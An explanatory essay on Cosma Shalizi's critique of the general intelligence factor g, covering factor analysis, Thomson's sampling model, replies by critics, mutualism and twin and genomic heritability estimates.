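# Cosma Shalizi's "g, a Statistical Myth" and the case against a general intelligence factor

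## What did Shalizi claim about general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds too, and many psychologists attribute this to a single general ability, called g. In October 2007 the statistician Cosma Shalizi published *g, a Statistical Myth*, a blog essay against the main statistical argument for that explanation. That statistical argument relies on factor analysis, a technique that produces a general factor whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. Shalizi argued that finding such a factor is therefore no evidence that one ability causes the scores.

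### The posts of 2007

Shalizi came to statistics from physics. He earned a physics doctorate in 2001 and moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 2005, according to the university's page *Cosma Shalizi*. He says his deepest research interest is how to work out hidden causes from data, so the essay is not an attack on hidden causes as such. He also had a connection to declare, since some of the senior colleagues who would vote on his tenure had helped put together a volume of mostly hostile responses to *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's 1994 book on IQ and American society.

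The series began on 22 June 2007 with a dialogue about accents, *In Different Voices* (2007). An accent runs in families, varies with class and race, and (Shalizi supposed) hardly changes after adolescence, yet children learn it from the people around them. So the same features in IQ scores would not show that the scores reflect something innate. At the end, one of the two speakers calls g "a statistical artifact, or better yet a myth" and leaves the reasons for another time.

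Some readers took this as a denial that genes affect the mind at all. Two days later, in *Those Voices Again* (2007), Shalizi accepted that genetic differences may well affect how easily people learn various mental skills. But he rejected the idea of one quantity, "intelligence", that measures how well a mind works. He compared it to a single "immunity" that would measure how well a body fights off infection, which is not how immune systems work.

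The economics blogger Megan McArdle objected in July that the accent example did not address the evidence from twin and adoption studies, which IQ researchers mostly cite. The sociologist Kieran Healy replied, in the comments under *Poking the Sloth* (2007), that those studies rest on the assumption that g is the sort of thing one can measure. McArdle had a point, though, because an analogy can show that an inference is unsafe without addressing the other evidence for its conclusion. Shalizi blamed himself for trying to be cute instead of clear. He set out to explain everything in one post, but it grew unwieldy, so he split it. *Yet More on the Heritability and Malleability of IQ* (2007), published on 27 September, argues that existing estimates of heritability are unreliable and do not show whether IQ can change. The essay on g followed on 18 October. In *IQ, and Mental Testing More Generally*,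 a notebook page last updated in July 2025, he still calls these subjects "dead ends, of almost no scientific value".

### From correlated scores to one factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together across a group of people. A correlation of 1 means that one score determines the other exactly, and 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship. Scores on mental tests nearly all correlate positively, a finding that psychologists call the positive manifold. Factor analysis describes the whole table of correlations with a few constructed variables, called factors. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

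Suppose that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern-finding have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor, and that nothing else connects them. Put every score on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the usual measure of how spread out scores are). A vocabulary score is then 0.8 times the person's value on the factor plus a remainder. An arithmetic score is 0.7 times that same value plus a remainder of its own, and the remainders have nothing to do with each other or with the factor. All that the two scores share is the factor, so their correlation has to be the product of their loadings:

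- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and pattern-finding: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- arithmetic and pattern-finding: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation that remains when a third variable, here the factor, is held fixed. To calculate it, one first subtracts the product of the two tests' loadings from their observed correlation. For vocabulary and arithmetic, that gives 0.56 − 0.56 = 0. The result is also zero for the other two pairs. Among people with the same value on the factor, vocabulary scores do not help predict arithmetic scores.

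Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor describes. For these three tests, the shares are 64, 49 and 36 percent, or about half on average. The arithmetic would be the same whether or not the factor stood for anything real.

### Spearman's theory and its successors

The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a schoolchild's grade in a subject, such as English, is the sum of a general factor common to all subjects, a factor specific to that subject, and noise. He assumed that the specific factors do not correlate with one another, so the general factor has to account for every correlation between subjects.

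Spearman's theory could be proved wrong, but three tests are usually too few to do it. They supply three correlations, and the theory has three loadings to adjust, so one can usually find loadings that fit. With four tests, the theory makes a prediction that can fail. If a memory test with a loading of 0.5 is added to the example, it should correlate 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with pattern-finding. The correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic times the correlation between pattern-finding and memory is then 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168. The correlation between vocabulary and memory times the correlation between arithmetic and pattern-finding is 0.40 × 0.42, which is also 0.168. The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once. *Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016), a textbook chapter, derives this "tetrad equation" for any four tests under Spearman's theory.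 If vocabulary and arithmetic instead correlated 0.70, the first product would be 0.21 and the equation would fail. The two tests would then have a partial correlation of about 0.33 that the general factor could not explain.

Spearman checked the tetrad equations on his school grades and found that they held approximately, except for music, which he concluded did not depend on general intelligence. He inferred that a single general factor must exist. Shalizi calls this inference a fallacy even on Spearman's own data, because other arrangements of causes satisfy the same equations. One is the sampling model that Godfrey Thomson devised in the 1910s, in which each test draws on many independent abilities and shares some of them with other tests. Later researchers gave larger and more varied batteries of tests and found that the equations failed by more than chance could explain. Shalizi doubts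 that anyone still seriously defends g in Spearman's original sense.

Psychologists kept g but gave up the claim that it was the only thing tests had in common. Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, developed a form of factor analysis with several common factors. In many later models, a leading factor, still called g, accounts for most of the correlation between tests, and smaller factors account for the rest. Other models are hierarchical. The analyst extracts several factors from the tests, finds that those factors correlate, extracts factors from them, and repeats this until one remains at the top, which is also called g. John Carroll was a prominent advocate of this method.

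Shalizi concedes that one could see these changes as reasonable repairs that keep the working parts of a theory and replace the broken ones. But each extra factor makes the model easier to fit. Seven tests have 21 correlations between them. By the counting rule in Shalizi's chapter, a model with one factor has 7 free numbers with which to match those 21, a model with two has 13, and a model with three has 18. A fourth factor brings the count to 22, and the correlations can then no longer be evidence against the model. Models with two or three factors still make predictions that could turn out wrong, but the later theories lack Spearman's direct inference from a pattern in the data to a single cause.

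### Summarising and testing

Much of Shalizi's case depends on the difference between two uses of factor analysis. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher has no model in advance and looks for weighted sums of the measurements that summarise them well. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher starts with a model and tests whether the correlations are consistent with it, as Spearman did with his tetrads.

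Shalizi teaches the exploratory kind and does not object to it. *g, a Statistical Myth* illustrates it with data on ten attributes of car models, which he reduces to two variables that together describe 83 percent of the variance. The first is essentially the car's size. It increases with price, engine size, number of passengers, length, wheelbase, weight, width, horsepower and turning radius, and decreases with gas mileage. The second, uncorrelated with the first, contrasts price and horsepower with passenger room. Sports cars are at one end and minivans at the other.

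Strictly speaking, these are principal components, weighted sums that capture as much of the total variation as possible, whereas factor analysis tries to explain the correlations between variables. When Shalizi ran a true factor analysis with two factors on the same cars, the first factor looked much like the first component, but he could find no sensible meaning for the second.

"Size" is still a good summary. In his lecture notes *Principal Components* (2009), a different set of 388 cars from the 2004 model year yields nearly the same two variables, one contrasting size with fuel economy and the other contrasting sporty cars with boxy ones. But nobody supposes that a hidden quantity of bigness inside a car sets its wheelbase, price and turning circle. The first component is a weighted sum of measurements, and it can recur across data sets without causing any of the things measured.

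If the two variables were the real causes, horsepower and gas mileage should have no partial correlation after controlling for those two causes. Shalizi checked this, and the model clearly failed. He admits that he does not teach his students to run this check. He reports that the "Big Five" theory of personality, which reduces character to five factors, also fails confirmatory tests, even on questionnaires that psychologists designed around it.

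Failing a test of this kind rules out the model, but passing is only weak evidence for it, because very different sets of causes can produce nearly the same correlations. Shalizi objects that research on g draws conclusions about causes from the exploratory method, which was only ever a way of summarising data.

### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

Arguments about the essay easily become confused because people use the same words for different things. In one sense, g is a weighted sum of test scores that describes much of their variation. Shalizi does not dispute that anyone can calculate this sum, or that it may help predict college grades or salaries. A different battery of tests would give a somewhat different sum.

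Another is g as a cause, one real property of people that makes their scores rise and fall together. Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, describe this as the field's standard view for more than a century, but they reject it. They argue that an IQ is an index researchers build from scores, and that no single underlying trait produces it.

Going from g as a summary of test scores to g as their cause is difficult, because the scores don't determine a person's level of g. Even if Spearman had been right and repeated testing had removed all the noise, ten tests would give ten equations, one for each score, with eleven unknowns: g and ten specific factors. A person who scored high on everything might have a high g and ordinary specific abilities, or an ordinary g and ten high specific ones. Shalizi gives this problem little weight. He says that if factor analysis could establish that the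 cause existed, the lack of an exact measurement would be a reason to look for a better one.

General competence, the ability of one system to do many different kinds of task well, is distinct from both kinds of g, which concern differences between people. If everyone in a group had exactly the same abilities, there would be no correlations between tests and so no g, but they could all still read a map and keep accounts. Psychologists and computer scientists do not always mean the same thing by "general intelligence", and *Defining Intelligence* proposes a common vocabulary for the two fields. Shalizi disputes the step from g as a summary to g as a cause, and his argument is no reason to doubt that people are generally competent.

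### The stopped watch

The essay's title suggests a stronger claim than its argument supports. By "myth" Shalizi meant the belief that a general factor shows anything beyond the positive correlations among the tests. When the group blog Crooked Timber summarised the essay in a post, the political blogger Andrew Sullivan called the post another expression of the "conventional left-liberal view". Farrell (2007), in *Missing the g-spot*, answered that the essay was a critique of method that people could accept without holding left-liberal views. Farrell was a friendly reader, whom Shalizi had thanked for suggestions on the September post, but Shalizi also describes the essay this way in its text.

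Shalizi also thinks that a single general ability fits badly with what neuroscience and cognitive psychology have found, and that there are many reasons to reject it. That argument needs its own evidence, and he uses a comparison to separate it from his statistical argument. Someone looks at a watch and says that it is 12 o'clock, and a friend points out that the watch has stopped at 12. The friend is saying only that the watch is no evidence either way, and it may still be noon. Similarly, Shalizi allows that one variable may really be behind success in almost all human mental performance. Someone could find out whether it is noon by looking at the sun or at how short the shadows are, but Shalizi charged that, as far as he could tell, no defender of g had done anything comparable. This claim about what other researchers had published is much easier to dispute than the algebra in his statistical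 argument.

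## Do correlated test scores show a common cause?

Shalizi shows that positive correlations among test scores produce a leading factor whatever causes them. He then shows that thousands of unrelated abilities can produce the same pattern of correlations that Spearman took as a sign of a single general ability. The algebra is sound in both arguments, and his critics mostly dispute what follows from it.

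### Why a general factor always appears

If scores on a set of tests all correlate positively, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person has only positive weights. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling every weight would make the sum vary more.) When each score is scaled to have a variance of 1, each pair of tests adds twice the product of their two weights and their correlation to the variance of the sum. If one weight is positive and the other negative, the pair reduces the variance, so changing all the negative weights to positive increases it. For example, if two tests correlate at 0.5, adding their scores gives a variance of 3, while subtracting one from the other gives a variance of 1.

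If all the correlations between test scores are positive, one factor must describe more of the variance than any other, and every test must have a positive loading on it. *g, a Statistical Myth* shows this by applying the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about square tables of positive numbers, to factor analysis. Extracting factors from factors makes no difference, and Shalizi cites a 2004 proof by Wim Krijnen that positive correlations alone guarantee a single factor at the top of the hierarchy.

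The theorem does not determine how much variance the leading factor describes, so Shalizi ran simulations. He invented five tests and drew each correlation between them at random from the range 0 to 1, discarding any table of correlations that no real data could have. His first table had correlations from 0.002 to 0.823. When he generated scores with these correlations for 1,000 imaginary subjects, one factor described 0.559 of the variance. The mean share over 1,000 random tables was 0.471. It fell to 0.432 with six tests, and to 0.289 when he limited the correlations to the range 0 to 0.5. He estimates that g usually describes about a third of the variance on real intelligence tests.

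He also dropped the test with the lowest loading, as a test maker might. The factor's share of the variance rose from 0.559 to 0.679, although he had built no common factor into the data.

A formal test still rejects the one-factor model for that first table. Tests 1 and 5 have loadings of 0.782 and 0.668, so they would correlate at about 0.52 if the factor were all they shared, but they correlate at 0.241. The random tables therefore refute only the argument that g must be real because it describes so much of the variance. Someone could still argue for g from a one-factor model that fits the data, as Spearman did.

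### Independent abilities that look like one

Shalizi answers that argument with Thomson's sampling model, which Thomson first tried out in 1914. Shalizi's version has 11 tests and a shared pool of 500 abilities. Each test uses a random number of abilities from the pool and a random number that no other test uses. The total came to 2,766 abilities, all statistically independent of one another. A test score is the sum of the abilities the test uses, plus a little noise. Only three abilities were used in all 11 tests, and because every test used at least 232 abilities, no single ability could account for as much as half a percent of the variance in any score.

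Shalizi gave these tests to 1,000 simulated people. One factor described 47.8 percent of the variance, and the loadings ranged from 0.416 to 0.955. This time the formal test did not reject the one-factor model (p = 0.709). If the model were true, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large 71 percent of the time.

Shalizi does not derive this result, but the derivation is short. Suppose one test uses n₁ abilities, s₁ of them from the pool, and another uses n₂, of which s₂ come from the pool. Each draws at random from the same 500, so on average they have s₁ × s₂ / 500 abilities in common. If every ability varies equally, the variance of each score is proportional to the number of abilities in it, and the covariance of two scores is proportional to the number they share. The correlation is therefore about

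s₁ × s₂ / (500 × √(n₁ × n₂)).

This splits into one term for each test, s₁ / √(500 × n₁) and s₂ / √(500 × n₂). The two terms multiply to give the correlation, just as loadings do under a one-factor model. They also come close to the loadings that Shalizi's software found:

| Test | Abilities from the pool (s) | Abilities in all (n) | s / √(500 × n) | Loading in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
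| 1 | 478 | 506 | 0.95 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 326 | 388 | 0.74 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 229 | 702 | 0.39 | 0.416 |
| 11 | 378 | 711 | 0.63 | 0.634 |

The first run made g look stronger than this model usually does. In that run, the tests happened to draw 343 abilities each from the pool, where 250 would be typical, so they overlapped more. When Shalizi repeated the procedure 1,000 times, the factor described 29.0% of the variance on average, close to the formula's prediction of about 29.5%.

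So a one-factor model can fit very well even when there is no single cause. In Thomson's model, this requires many abilities and haphazard overlap between tests. With only a few abilities, the correlations can still all be positive, but a one-factor model usually won't fit.

### Do test makers build the correlations in?

The most detailed reply is *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard (2013). It appeared on the blog Human Varieties, which the economics writer Noah Smith (2013) described in *Nuthin' but a 'g' thang* as mostly an attempt to prove that black people are less intelligent than white people. That is a good reason to check Dalliard's sources, but many of them are ordinary psychometric studies, and the argument does not depend on the blog's other views.

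Shalizi wrote that tests correlate "because that's how we design tests", and compared finding a dominant factor among them to listing large square numbers and discovering that none is prime. Dalliard's first objection is to this explanation of the positive correlations. If test design alone produced them, a designer who set out to measure unrelated abilities ought to get many correlations near zero.

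Some test designers who rejected g have still produced batteries that yield a g factor. Richard Woodcock built the 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery on the view that g was a statistical artifact. Its 29 subtests all correlate positively, with correlations from 0.046 to 0.728, and in John Carroll's reanalysis of the data, g accounted for 59 percent of the variance the subtests shared. Another battery, the Cognitive Assessment System, is based on a theory that rejects g and divides intelligence into four processes. When researchers analysed it together with a later Woodcock-Johnson, they could not distinguish the two batteries' g factors. In the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, twins and their family members took 42 tests from three batteries. All 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, although the three sets of developers had no reason to make their tests agree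 with one another's.

Some pairs of tests appear not to correlate positively. J. P. Guilford, who believed in as many as 160 separate abilities, reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of his correlations were indistinguishable from zero. His subjects were mostly university students, whose narrow range of scores weakens correlations. A 1988 reanalysis corrected for this and other distortions and found only positive correlations. The mathematician Warren Smith found a correlation of −0.22 in Thurstone's 1938 data, between a vocabulary test and a test of telling pictures of left hands from right hands. But he had picked out the most negative of 1,596 correlations in a sample of 240 people, so chance could account for much of it.

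Dalliard is right about this, and Shalizi partly agrees. Elsewhere in his essay, he writes that almost any battery of mental tests will show positive correlations. Shalizi's two statements are hard to reconcile, and the evidence favours the second. Test makers did not create the pattern, though they may well strengthen it by discarding tests that fit badly.

The positive correlations among real test scores still need an explanation. Shalizi's random tables don't explain them, because he made the correlations in those tables positive himself. Commenters under Dalliard's post found the real correlations surprising, since engineers usually have to give up one good quality to get another. A car with more horsepower costs more and burns more fuel, whereas people who read well also tend to be good at arithmetic.

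Still, Noah Smith pointed out that two unrelated skills could also produce these correlations. Suppose people can solve most simple problems either by picturing them or by manipulating symbols. Almost every test would then draw on both skills, so almost every pair of tests would correlate positively. A purely visual test and a purely symbolic test would not correlate with each other, but each would correlate with all the other tests, and researchers might attribute that one zero correlation to error.

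### A total or a cause

Dalliard's last objection is that the sampling model, if true, would explain g without showing that it is unreal. Height is a sum of the lengths of many bones, and people still differ in height. Another critic of Shalizi compared g to the total weight of a pile of rocks, which is real even though the rocks' weights are independent of one another.

In Thomson's model, the correlation between a test and the sum of a person's 500 shared abilities is s / √(500 × n), the same expression as the test's loading on the factor. So the factor that Shalizi's software found was an estimate of each simulated person's total ability across the whole pool, not an illusion produced by the method. Tredoux (2025) goes further in *A gaggle of g's*, arguing that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point.

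But in Thomson's model, the total results from the separate abilities and does not cause them. Suppose a treatment improved 50 of the 500 abilities. Scores would rise only on tests that use some of those 50, and the total would rise because those abilities had improved. If g is a cause, anything that raised g would raise every score, in proportion to the test's loading. Dalliard says the choice between the models is in many ways "a distinction without a difference". That is fair for an employer who only wants to predict how recruits will do, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know how to make people think better.

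Shalizi and Dalliard are largely arguing about different claims. Dalliard accepts that there may be no single cause in the brain, but insists that a general score measures an important difference between people. Here he is defending g as a summary, which Shalizi never attacked. But Dalliard also calls g the "central, genetically rooted source" of differences in cognitive ability, and a total is not a source of the things it adds up. To show that g is such a source, he needs evidence from outside the correlations, such as genetic and brain studies.

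### Looking for evidence that separates the models

Correlations between tests are unlikely to show whether the scores have a common cause. In *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the sampling model as a serious rival to Spearman's. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, describes the two as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi points out that a model with a few factors confines people's expected scores to a small region of all the possible combinations, while Thomson's model, with more abilities than tests, does not. He wonders whether this difference could be used to tell the models apart. It could not distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's original theory, which includes a specific ability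 for each test and so also lets expected scores fall anywhere.

Dalliard relies on agreement between different test batteries. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted a g factor from each of the three batteries in the Minnesota twin study and found that the three factors correlated perfectly. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reported the same finding with five batteries. Dalliard argues that under the sampling model each battery should have its own g, made up of whatever abilities its tests draw on.

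That does not follow if the batteries draw widely on one pool. In Thomson's model the factor is the pool total, so two batteries that sample the same pool at random should have the same factor, even if they share no tests. Johnson's result rules out a version in which different batteries draw on mostly separate sets of abilities. It also contradicts Shalizi's remark that a different battery would give a different common factor, at least for large and varied batteries. It does not show whether the batteries all measure a total or a cause.

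Brain damage is harder to explain with the sampling model. Dalliard quotes an objection by Arthur Jensen, the leading modern defender of g. If two tests correlate because they use many of the same abilities, an injury that ruins performance on one should damage performance on the other. In Shalizi's simulation, test 2 uses 388 abilities and shares about 312 of them with test 1, so nobody could lose all of test 2's abilities and still do well on test 1. Yet Jensen described people who were severely impaired in one ability but showed no impairment in others that normally correlate highly with it. He compared the mind to two electric motors that run off one battery. Both slow down as the battery runs low, but if one motor breaks, the other keeps going.

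Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, compared the main models using the effects of localised brain injuries, which cause local rather than global deficits. They conclude that this fits models with a general factor at the top and possibly one form of the sampling model, but not the other rivals. This evidence is not decisive against every kind of overlap, because Shalizi's version adds abilities together. If a task instead fails whenever one necessary part is missing, an injury to a part that only test 2 needs could ruin performance on test 2 without affecting test 1.

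Jensen also objected that repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards must have a lot in common, yet they correlate less than vocabulary does with arranging patterned blocks. A defender of sampling can always reply that vocabulary and blocks share more abilities than they appear to, but this is circular if the only evidence for the overlap is the correlation it is meant to explain.

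Shalizi considers the model's biggest problem to be that it makes g look too strong. His simulated scores easily passed the check for a single factor, but scores from real batteries such as the Wechsler fail it. Real tests of similar kinds share something beyond g, so they cannot be drawing at random from one uniform pool. Shalizi offered the model only as proof that the usual signs of a common cause can appear without one, not as a serious account of thinking, so it does not have to be true to serve its purpose.

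### Abilities that help one another

Two later theories are meant to be more realistic about the mind, still without treating g as a cause. According to mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. A large vocabulary helps a child follow explanations and so learn to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out the meanings of new words.

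For example, suppose each person has a natural limit for vocabulary and another for reasoning, and the two limits are unrelated and vary equally. Each ability settles at its own limit plus 0.3 times the other ability. Solving the two equations shows that each ability is a mixture of both limits, so the abilities correlate across people at 0.6 / 1.09, or about 0.55. With many abilities that all help one another, every correlation is positive and a general factor appears, though nothing in the model corresponds to it.

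Process overlap theory, from Kovacs and Conway, is closer to Thomson's. Each test uses several mental processes, but the overlap is not random. Most tests use the processes that control attention and hold information in mind, while only verbal tests use verbal processes and only spatial tests use spatial ones. This explains why similar tests correlate more than g alone would predict. The theory also treats the widely shared processes as bottlenecks, so someone with poor attention may fail a verbal problem despite good verbal skills.

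Mutualism predicts that a child who is ahead in one ability should later gain in others, which researchers can check by testing the same children repeatedly. Ren and colleagues (2026) reported this pattern in 160 Chinese schoolchildren for fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and associative learning (forming connections between pieces of information). Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, could not obtain the data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models to them. Ren's type of model again gave a positive effect, although only the effect of learning on later intelligence was statistically significant. Two models that ran time backwards implied effects in the opposite direction, another showed no effect, and one with no direct influence between the abilities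 fitted very well. Ren's data are therefore no evidence for mutualism, although this result does not refute it.

*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that more than one theory has trouble explaining. One of its four studies tested 313 children in Cyprus three times, a year apart, on attention, working memory and two kinds of reasoning. A strong general factor appeared each time, and the children's ranking on it stayed much the same. But children who improved more than expected in one area were no more likely than others to do so in the rest, and none of the 24 possible effects of one area on later performance in another was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

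Mutualism predicts that one ability will help another grow. A general cause that grew faster in some children than in others should also have made their abilities improve together. The results fit better with a stable general trait, or with influences that had most of their effect before the study began. But measures of change are noisier than measures of level, and a year may be too long a gap to detect one ability helping another.

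The same researchers also gave 30 sessions of attention training to 155 children aged five to seven. If abilities strongly reinforce one another, better attention should have improved other skills, but the researchers ran 64 models and none showed a reliable effect on skills the children had not practised. The study had no untrained comparison group, and its measures of working memory and mathematics were weak or unstable, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

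## Do heritability and other outside evidence show that g is real?

Identical twins who grow up in different homes still get similar IQ scores, and many people take this as evidence that intelligence is a single inherited thing. Shalizi replied that the usual estimates of heritability are unreliable, and that a heritable score need not have a single cause. Both replies have held up fairly well, although DNA studies now leave little doubt that genes affect cognitive scores. But Shalizi was wrong to claim that nobody had made a case for g except from factor analysis.

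### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance, in a given population and range of environments, that is associated with genetic differences between people. It doesn't measure how far genes control the trait itself. For example, genes control the number of eyes people have almost completely, but nearly everyone with fewer than two eyes lost one to an accident or disease, so the heritability of eye number is close to zero.

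IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so two people picked at random typically differ by about 21 points. If the heritability of IQ were 0.75, two people with identical genes but random circumstances would still typically differ by about 11.

Until recently, researchers had to infer heritability from how much relatives resemble one another. *Yet More on the Heritability and Malleability of IQ* sets out the standard model, which treats a trait as the sum of four independent parts:

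- A, the separate effects of individual genes, added up
- D, the effects of particular combinations of genes
- C, the environment that children in one family share
- S, everything specific to the individual, including measurement error

Narrow heritability is A's share of the total variance, and broad heritability is the share of A and D together.

Identical twins who grow up together have A, D and C in common. If they grow up in unrelated homes they have only A and D in common, so the correlation between their scores should equal the broad heritability. Fraternal twins share half the variance in A, a quarter of the variance in D, and all of C, provided that their parents are no more alike genetically than any other two people. Psychologists often estimate heritability by doubling the gap between the two kinds of twins who grew up together. With each letter standing for a share of the variance,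 that gives

2 × [(A + D + C) − (½A + ¼D + C)] = A + 1½D.

The family environment cancels out, but D counts one and a half times, so the estimate is too high whenever combinations of genes matter.

### Twins who share a womb and a town

Studies of identical twins raised apart put the broad heritability of IQ at 0.7 to 0.8, while comparisons among other kinds of relatives put it at about 0.5. If the model were right, the two methods would give the same estimate.

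The model leaves out the womb environment that twins raised apart still shared. In 1997 Bernie Devlin, Michael Daniels and Kathryn Roeder pooled 212 correlations covering 50,470 pairs of people and added a term for the environment before and around birth. Their model fitted much better than the old one, and better than a rival in which heritability rises with age. It gave a narrow heritability of 0.34 (95 percent credible interval 0.27 to 0.40) and a broad heritability of 0.48 (0.43 to 0.54). The shared womb accounted for another 0.20 of the variance in twins, but only 0.05 in other siblings. Together, broad heritability and the shared womb account for 0.68 of the variance in twins, nearly the figure that researchers studying separated twins had attributed to genes alone.

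Shalizi considered this the best estimate available, and disclosed that Roeder was a senior colleague. But he didn't trust it very far, partly because twins "raised apart" often grew up in similar environments. He quotes figures from older twin studies collected by the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner. Among 35 separated pairs, the correlation was 0.83 for twins who grew up in the same town and 0.67 for twins in different towns. In another sample of 38 pairs, it was 0.86 for twins in similar communities and 0.26 for twins in dissimilar ones. Shalizi gives little weight to that last contrast because the groups are tiny, but in every comparison Bronfenbrenner lists, the correlation is higher for twins from more similar environments. The pooled data could not correct for this. Devlin and colleagues had found only five usable studies of identical twins raised apart, none with more than 60 pairs.

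### Traditions that look like genes

Suppose that accents, Shalizi's earlier example of something learned, have a true heritability of zero, and that someone applies the same methods to them. Separated twins were born in the same place at the same time, and adoption agencies tend to place children with similar kinds of family, so the twins' accents would be more alike than those of two random people. The standard method would attribute all of that resemblance to genes, and it would also find latitude and longitude heritable.

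A better study would test whether separated twins resemble each other more than they resemble unrelated children adopted into the same home. Shalizi could not find such a study of IQ that met the necessary conditions.

People tend to marry within their social class, so some genetic variants become more common among the well-off. If well-off children also get better schooling, those variants will predict IQ even if they have no effect on the brain.

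The model also assumes that the effects of genes and environments add up. This assumption fails for phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder. Children with the disorder become severely disabled if they eat a normal amount of the amino acid phenylalanine, but develop normally on a diet low in it, so the damage can't be divided into a share from the gene and a share from the diet. For ordinary variation in IQ, Shalizi relies on a study by the psychologist Eric Turkheimer and colleagues, who found that broad heritability rose from nearly zero in poor families to about 0.8 in well-off ones. This is one study with a crude measure of social status, and Shalizi warns against drawing causal conclusions from it. But his point would hold even if heritability rose with status in only some countries, because there would still be no single figure for the heritability of IQ.

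### What DNA studies have added

Geneticists can now check whether strangers who share slightly more DNA also have more similar test scores. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the complete genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It estimated the narrow-sense heritability of fluid intelligence at 0.33 with this method and 0.41 by comparing relatives in the same database.

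Their results also support Shalizi's worry about place. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* (2025), the geneticist Sasha Gusev shows that the estimates for fluid intelligence and education fell as the researchers corrected for more regional differences. The estimates fell from 0.48 to 0.61 before these corrections to 0.40 to 0.43 after a correction for ancestry, and then to 0.32 to 0.34 after corrections for birthplace. The estimate for height barely changed. Gusev adds that nobody knows whether the final correction removes too little or too much.

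Studies within families avoid this problem because chance, not neighbourhood, determines which half of a parent's genes a child inherits. van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, estimated the heritability due to common genetic variants at 0.23 in the general population and 0.21 within families. The family estimate has a standard error of 0.094, so on its own it is compatible with values from about 0.03 to 0.39. But they also cite a more precise estimate of 0.19, with a standard error of 0.027, from the family study by Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*. Tradition and geography cannot account for that estimate. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*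 (2022), which compared 178,086 siblings, found smaller genetic effects on cognitive ability within families than in the population, so some of the effect estimated in population studies does come from outside the child's own genes.

Another method relies on variation in how much DNA siblings share. The average is half, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If genes affect a trait, pairs who share 54 percent should be more alike in it than pairs who share 46 percent. Markel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Nature, nurture, and socioeconomic outcomes*, applied this method to about 80,000 sibling pairs and found a sizeable genetic influence on cognitive performance. For education and earnings, they found firmer evidence of influence from the family environment than from genes.

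| Score | Method | Heritability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | Twins, other relatives and adoptees | 0.34 narrow, 0.48 broad | Devlin, Daniels and Roeder |
| General intelligence | Twins, and siblings with differing genetic overlap | 0.6 to 0.8 | Earlier studies cited by van den Berg and colleagues |
| Fluid intelligence | Relatives in UK Biobank | 0.41 | Wainschtein and colleagues |
| Fluid intelligence | Whole genomes of unrelated people | 0.33 | Wainschtein and colleagues |
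| Fluid intelligence | Common variants, general population | 0.23 | van den Berg and colleagues |
| Fluid intelligence | Common variants, within families | 0.21 | van den Berg and colleagues |

Gusev argues that twin studies exaggerate heritability about twofold across many traits, because they count the effects of shared environments as genetic. That may be right, but part of the gap for intelligence comes from the test. UK Biobank's measure has only 13 or 14 questions. Scores from people who take it twice correlate at about 0.6, so up to 40 percent of the variance in a single score may be noise or passing change. Dividing the UK Biobank heritability estimate of 0.33 by 0.6 to correct for this gives 0.55, which is much closer to the twin estimates. The test also correlates at only about 0.55 with a fuller measure of general cognitive ability, so none of the UK Biobank figures estimates the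 heritability of g itself.

### Heritable traits can change

Even an exact figure for heritability would not show how far IQ can change. Height has a heritability of about 0.8 in developed countries, yet the average Norwegian man grew about 10 centimetres taller over the 20th century, or 2.5 centimetres per generation. The standard formula for natural selection calculates the change per generation by multiplying heritability by how far parents exceed the population average. For selection alone to produce that growth, Norwegian parents would have had to be about 3 centimetres taller than Norwegians in general. They were not, so nearly all the change came from the environment.

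Average IQ rose by two to three points per decade during the same century in every country for which Shalizi could find suitable records. With a heritability of 0.34, selection could explain this rise only if the average parent scored 14 to 22 points above the average person, and nobody has observed a gap close to that size.

Schooling seems to raise IQ too. The social scientists Christopher Winship and Sanders Korenman reanalysed the data behind *The Bell Curve* and estimated a gain of two to four points for each year of school after eighth grade. They controlled for earlier IQ, because brighter children may stay in school longer, but other differences between the children could still have affected the result. A school-entry rule in Alberta gives cleaner evidence. Children born just before the cut-off date started school a year earlier than those born just after it, and scored about four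 points higher. In randomised trials with at-risk families, such as those with very small babies, children who received help scored 10 to 15 points higher than the others.

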